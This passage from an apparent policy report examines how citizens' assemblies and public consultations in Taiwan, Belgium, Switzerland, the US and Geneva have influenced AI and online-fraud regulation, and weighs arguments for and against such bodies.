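| 2023 | A law requires platforms to verify people who advertise financial products |
| October 2023 | The interior ministry announces fines for platforms that don't remove a reported investment scam within 24 hours |
| 21 March 2024 | The interior ministry says it is drafting an anti-fraud act |
| 23 March 2024 | The assembly meets |
| 17 April 2024 | The digital ministry discusses the results with large technology companies |
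| 9 May 2024 | The cabinet approves the draft act |
| 12 July 2024 | The legislature passes it |
| 31 July 2024 | The act becomes law |
| September 2024 | The digital ministry names four foreign platforms that must comply |

*Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading* (Chung, 2024), *解析打詐專法* (李, 2025) and Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan* describe the last stages. The legislature passed the act almost four months after the assembly, so "two months" fits only a separate amendment on electronic signatures, which passed in May.

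The assembly didn't start either reform. The day before it met, Taipei Times (2024) reported that the interior ministry planned to send the anti-fraud bill to the legislature by the end of April. The fines for leaving scams online were older still (Taipei Times, 2023). In an interview soon after the assembly, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs as *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*, Tang said the signature amendment was already before the legislature and had the endorsement of all three parties, which disagreed only about how quickly government bodies had to adopt it.

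The published poll results also contain no question on whether advertisers should prove their identity, although the government later required it. Tang told the interviewers that participants favoured digital signatures for advertisers, so the subject may have come up in their discussions. The assembly may have had more influence on labelling. Participants had wanted labels, and the cabinet's draft required advertisements to disclose deepfakes and other AI-generated images of people. A draft from before 23 March would show whether participants added this rule or only agreed with it. Without one, the assembly is a clear case of uptake with little sign of leverage. It probably didn't ease the bill's passage much either, because an opinion piece in Taipei Times (2024) said the bill passed with little debate and broad agreement.

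### What the law did to the advertisements

The act had a large effect on the advertisements Taiwanese users see. According to a Reuters investigation of internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, regulators threatened to fine the company $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and the company then hurried to verify advertisers. Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scam advertisements fell by 96% and those impersonating people by 94%.

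Verification probably accounts for only part of the fall. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan had also built an AI system to scan advertisements and opened a website where people could report them.

Meta's documents also show that its systems sent many of the blocked advertisements to users in other countries. A national assembly has no members from those countries, so it can recommend a rule that works at home but makes matters worse abroad. Singapore also requires platforms to verify all advertisers, so public anger over fraud may be enough to produce such a law without an assembly.

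### Belgium: a panel after the AI Act

Belgium organised a citizens' panel on AI as part of its presidency of the EU Council in the first half of 2024. According to FPS Foreign Affairs, the country's foreign ministry, officials sent 16,200 invitations and 1,070 people volunteered. The ministry chose 60, who met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April.

The EU institutions had already agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in December 2023, so the panel came too late to change it. Officials instead asked the panel for broad "visions" to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029 and Belgium's position in later talks. A ministry representative guaranteed that the work would reach politicians, but this didn't oblige any of them to respond.

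Some politicians and officials responded when the panel presented its nine messages on 25 May. The prime minister said in a video that the message had been heard and would be taken into account, and invited the participants to a meeting. The chief of staff of a vice-president of the European Commission said the report would be useful to the next Commission. Dragoș Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the AI Act, gave the most specific reply. He said the Act already contained some of the ideas, while others, such as those on education, were new. None promised a particular change. EU leaders adopted the strategic agenda about a month later, which left the panel little time to influence it.

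Petit and Oleart (2026) argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the panel served to build support for existing policies that suited large technology companies. They watched the sessions and found that most of the more than 40 experts came from research, consulting and business. Trade unions and digital rights campaigners were absent. When early sessions produced a lot of criticism of AI, the organisers changed how they chose experts for the last session to "re-balance" it. The final text called for private investment, low taxes and partnerships between governments and companies.

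This is good evidence that organisers steered the discussion, but the panel's conclusions don't quite fit that account. The Belgian EU Presidency's *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (2024) publicised participants' criticism that the AI Act treated deepfakes too leniently and neglected AI's environmental impact. An exercise designed only to endorse EU policy would not have produced or publicised such criticism. But the government risked little by publicising criticism of a law that it no longer had to negotiate.

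### Switzerland: twenty proposals from a university

EPFL, a federal technology institute in Lausanne, ran a similar exercise in French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 completed a survey and 177 said they were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers chose 40 of the 177 by weighted lottery. The 40 met over two weekends in November 2025, and the report followed in February 2026.

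The 40 participants made 20 proposals, some for society and some for politicians. They wanted a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance. These are more specific than the Belgian visions, so anyone can check whether the government has adopted them.

No authority had agreed to reply, and the report records no official answer. Two members of the national parliament spoke to the participants on the first day, but the organisers describe the results only as a way to inform later debate. The EPFL AI Center and a private foundation paid for the assembly.

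The organiser also had an interest in one of the proposals. Participants asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of where it should go, after an EPFL professor had given the introductory talk on AI. They might have asked for this anyway, since 57% of survey respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, against 10% for technology companies. Participants also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Still, an outside organiser would have made the funding proposal more convincing.

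Swiss citizens have a stronger option. Campaigners could turn a proposal such as the tax on job losses into a constitutional amendment and collect signatures for a national vote, as opponents of GM crops did. If they collected enough, the government would have to put the amendment to voters, whatever its view of the assembly's report.

### The US AI Action Plan: 10,068 comments

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited the public to comment on its plans for AI. By the 15 March deadline it had received 10,068 responses, according to NITRD, the government office that published them. The White House (2025) said the response showed Americans' deep interest in AI. It did not commit to answering each comment.

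The think tank IFP found that about 93% of the submissions came from individuals, and that more than 90% of those were extremely short. The remaining 755 came from companies, non-profits, universities, local governments and professional bodies.

Researchers have concentrated on this small share. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, compared the organisations' comments with the recommendations in the final plan. *The People Have Spoken*, by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, also studied what organisations asked for. Focusing on organisations is a sensible way to find detailed proposals, but it can't show whether the 9,313 individuals had any effect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a broader study of federal consultations on AI, made a similar choice. It analysed 2,664 of 13,698 comments, after removing mass campaigns and some others.

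Even a close match between an organisation's request and the plan would be weak evidence of influence, because the president had already ordered a plan to strengthen American "dominance" in AI and to prevent burdensome requirements on companies. A company that asked for less regulation was agreeing with a decision already made. Comments could more easily have influenced details, such as which permits for data centres to speed up.

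The plan doesn't bind federal agencies, as IAPP points out, although executive orders on data centre permits and AI exports do. So a commenter who persuaded the drafters would still have needed an agency to act.

A smaller consultation in California asked for comments on a draft. A group of experts wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published the draft in March 2025 and received just over 60 submissions. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. The final version summarises the criticism and explains how the experts dealt with it. Commenters could therefore compare the draft with the final text, which was impossible with the Action Plan because its request for comments came before there was a draft. The California report was advisory, however, and legislators were free to ignore it.

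### Rules agreed with companies

Companies often have a more direct route into policy than the public does. In Hong Kong, financial regulators considered stricter anti-scam measures that would have forced platforms to verify financial advertisers. The Reuters investigation found that Meta's staff instead helped the regulators draft a voluntary charter, which Google also signed. A Meta lobbyist told colleagues in July 2025 that the final wording "does not introduce new commitments or require additional product development". Hong Kong's regulators replied that verification was one of many ways to protect people, and that those involved in the charter had no power to impose it. That lack of power may explain why the charter was voluntary just as well as Meta's lobbying does. Even so, Meta helped write the charter, while Taiwan's 447 participants answered questions that others had written.

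The American government has also negotiated directly with AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

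Because the commitments are voluntary, the White House could agree to them without the comment period that a binding federal rule normally requires. For the Action Plan, the administration invited everyone to comment on its general priorities, but it then settled specific duties and dates with the companies that would have to carry them out. Negotiating with companies first has advantages, since they know what an auditor would need to see and can begin work without waiting for a law. But outsiders cannot enforce the accord as they could a binding rule, for example through a lawsuit like the one over English gene-editing labels.

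The standards for internal controls are the part that public input could still influence. A consultation would have to take place within weeks, and people who already follow AI policy would be much better placed to respond than a newly recruited panel.

### A citizens' track in Geneva

Some campaigners want to give the public a permanent place in international talks on AI. The United Nations planned its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July 2026 in Geneva, which is also due to host the next in a series of AI summits in 2027. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, proposes linking both to citizens' assemblies around the world. Officials would create "docking points", set stages in their process at which they must hear and consider the results of public deliberation. Funders would pay for local assemblies as well as international ones.

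The idea draws on a citizens' track on climate change launched at the UN climate summit in 2025. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, held an early planning session with the democracy section of the Swiss foreign ministry. More than 50 people attended. Some worried that technical language would keep communities out, or that "multistakeholder" talks mostly give power to people with money and specialist knowledge. Others doubted that the UN would welcome criticism.

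*Citizens' Track on AI Governance*, by Davies, describes a July workshop that supporters held at the UN's Geneva headquarters to plan practical steps. The twelve co-organisers were campaign groups, universities, research institutes and their networks. No government or UN body was among them, so the institutions that would have to create the docking points had not yet taken joint responsibility for the plan.

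Davies argues that participation can break deadlock between governments and make institutions harder for companies to capture. National exercises give less reason for confidence, because officials usually acted on public advice only when they had a decision to make and some interest in hearing it. The Global Dialogue is meant for cooperation and sharing good practice, so even a well-placed entry point for the assemblies would lead to discussion. A national government would still have to turn the result into a rule. The proposal is most likely to matter if a participating government promises to respond at home to the assemblies' recommendations.

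### The case against citizen bodies on AI

An assembly can be organised within weeks, which helps answer the objection that AI changes too quickly for assemblies. Taiwan's organisers held theirs on 23 March, less than seven weeks after consulting expert advisers. But it lasted one afternoon, which leaves little time to question experts or rewrite the options. The Belgian panel met three times over two months, but it began after the law was settled. A standing body could avoid repeating the slow work of recruitment. Participants at an Edinburgh event for 99 officials, professionals and members of the public recommended one for Britain, according to Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Its members would need to be replaced regularly, because people who spend years with officials and lobbyists may stop thinking like outsiders.

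Critics also doubt that ordinary people know enough. The Taiwanese participants' average score on a knowledge quiz rose only from about 3.5 correct answers to 4. About 85% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for the integrity of information, and 86% said the same of the government, which gives a minister little help in choosing between them. But participants seemed to respond to the arguments on a more difficult question, whether platforms should have to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content. Support for disclosure fell from 83% to 56% during the afternoon. A panel can be useful on questions like this, where people weigh openness against other aims, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether a particular audit can detect a dangerous model.

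The democratic objection to assemblies is harder to answer. Democracy Technologies, a news site about public participation, reports that critics accuse assemblies of taking power from elected representatives, and that such arguments helped to persuade Britain's Labour Party to drop a plan to introduce them. Maarten Demarsin, one of the Belgian organisers, replied that the aim was not to replace legislators. That is true of every assembly described here, but it also means officials can ignore the results. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, quoted by Petit and Oleart, goes further, arguing that an assembly asks everyone else to defer blindly to a few people they didn't choose, and that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many".

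Elected governments don't always give the public much say either. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. The White House accord was an agreement with companies and took effect without needing a vote in Congress. An assembly can't stand in for a legislature's approval, but its report can give legislators and journalists something specific to press ministers on. Petit and Oleart want assemblies to work with unions, parties and campaign groups, which can keep up the pressure after an assembly ends. Parliament could also promise in advance to debate the report and vote on its main proposals, which would be a firmer link than the one Denmark built between its conferences and its legislature. Elected representatives would still decide, but any who rejected the advice would have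 to do so publicly.
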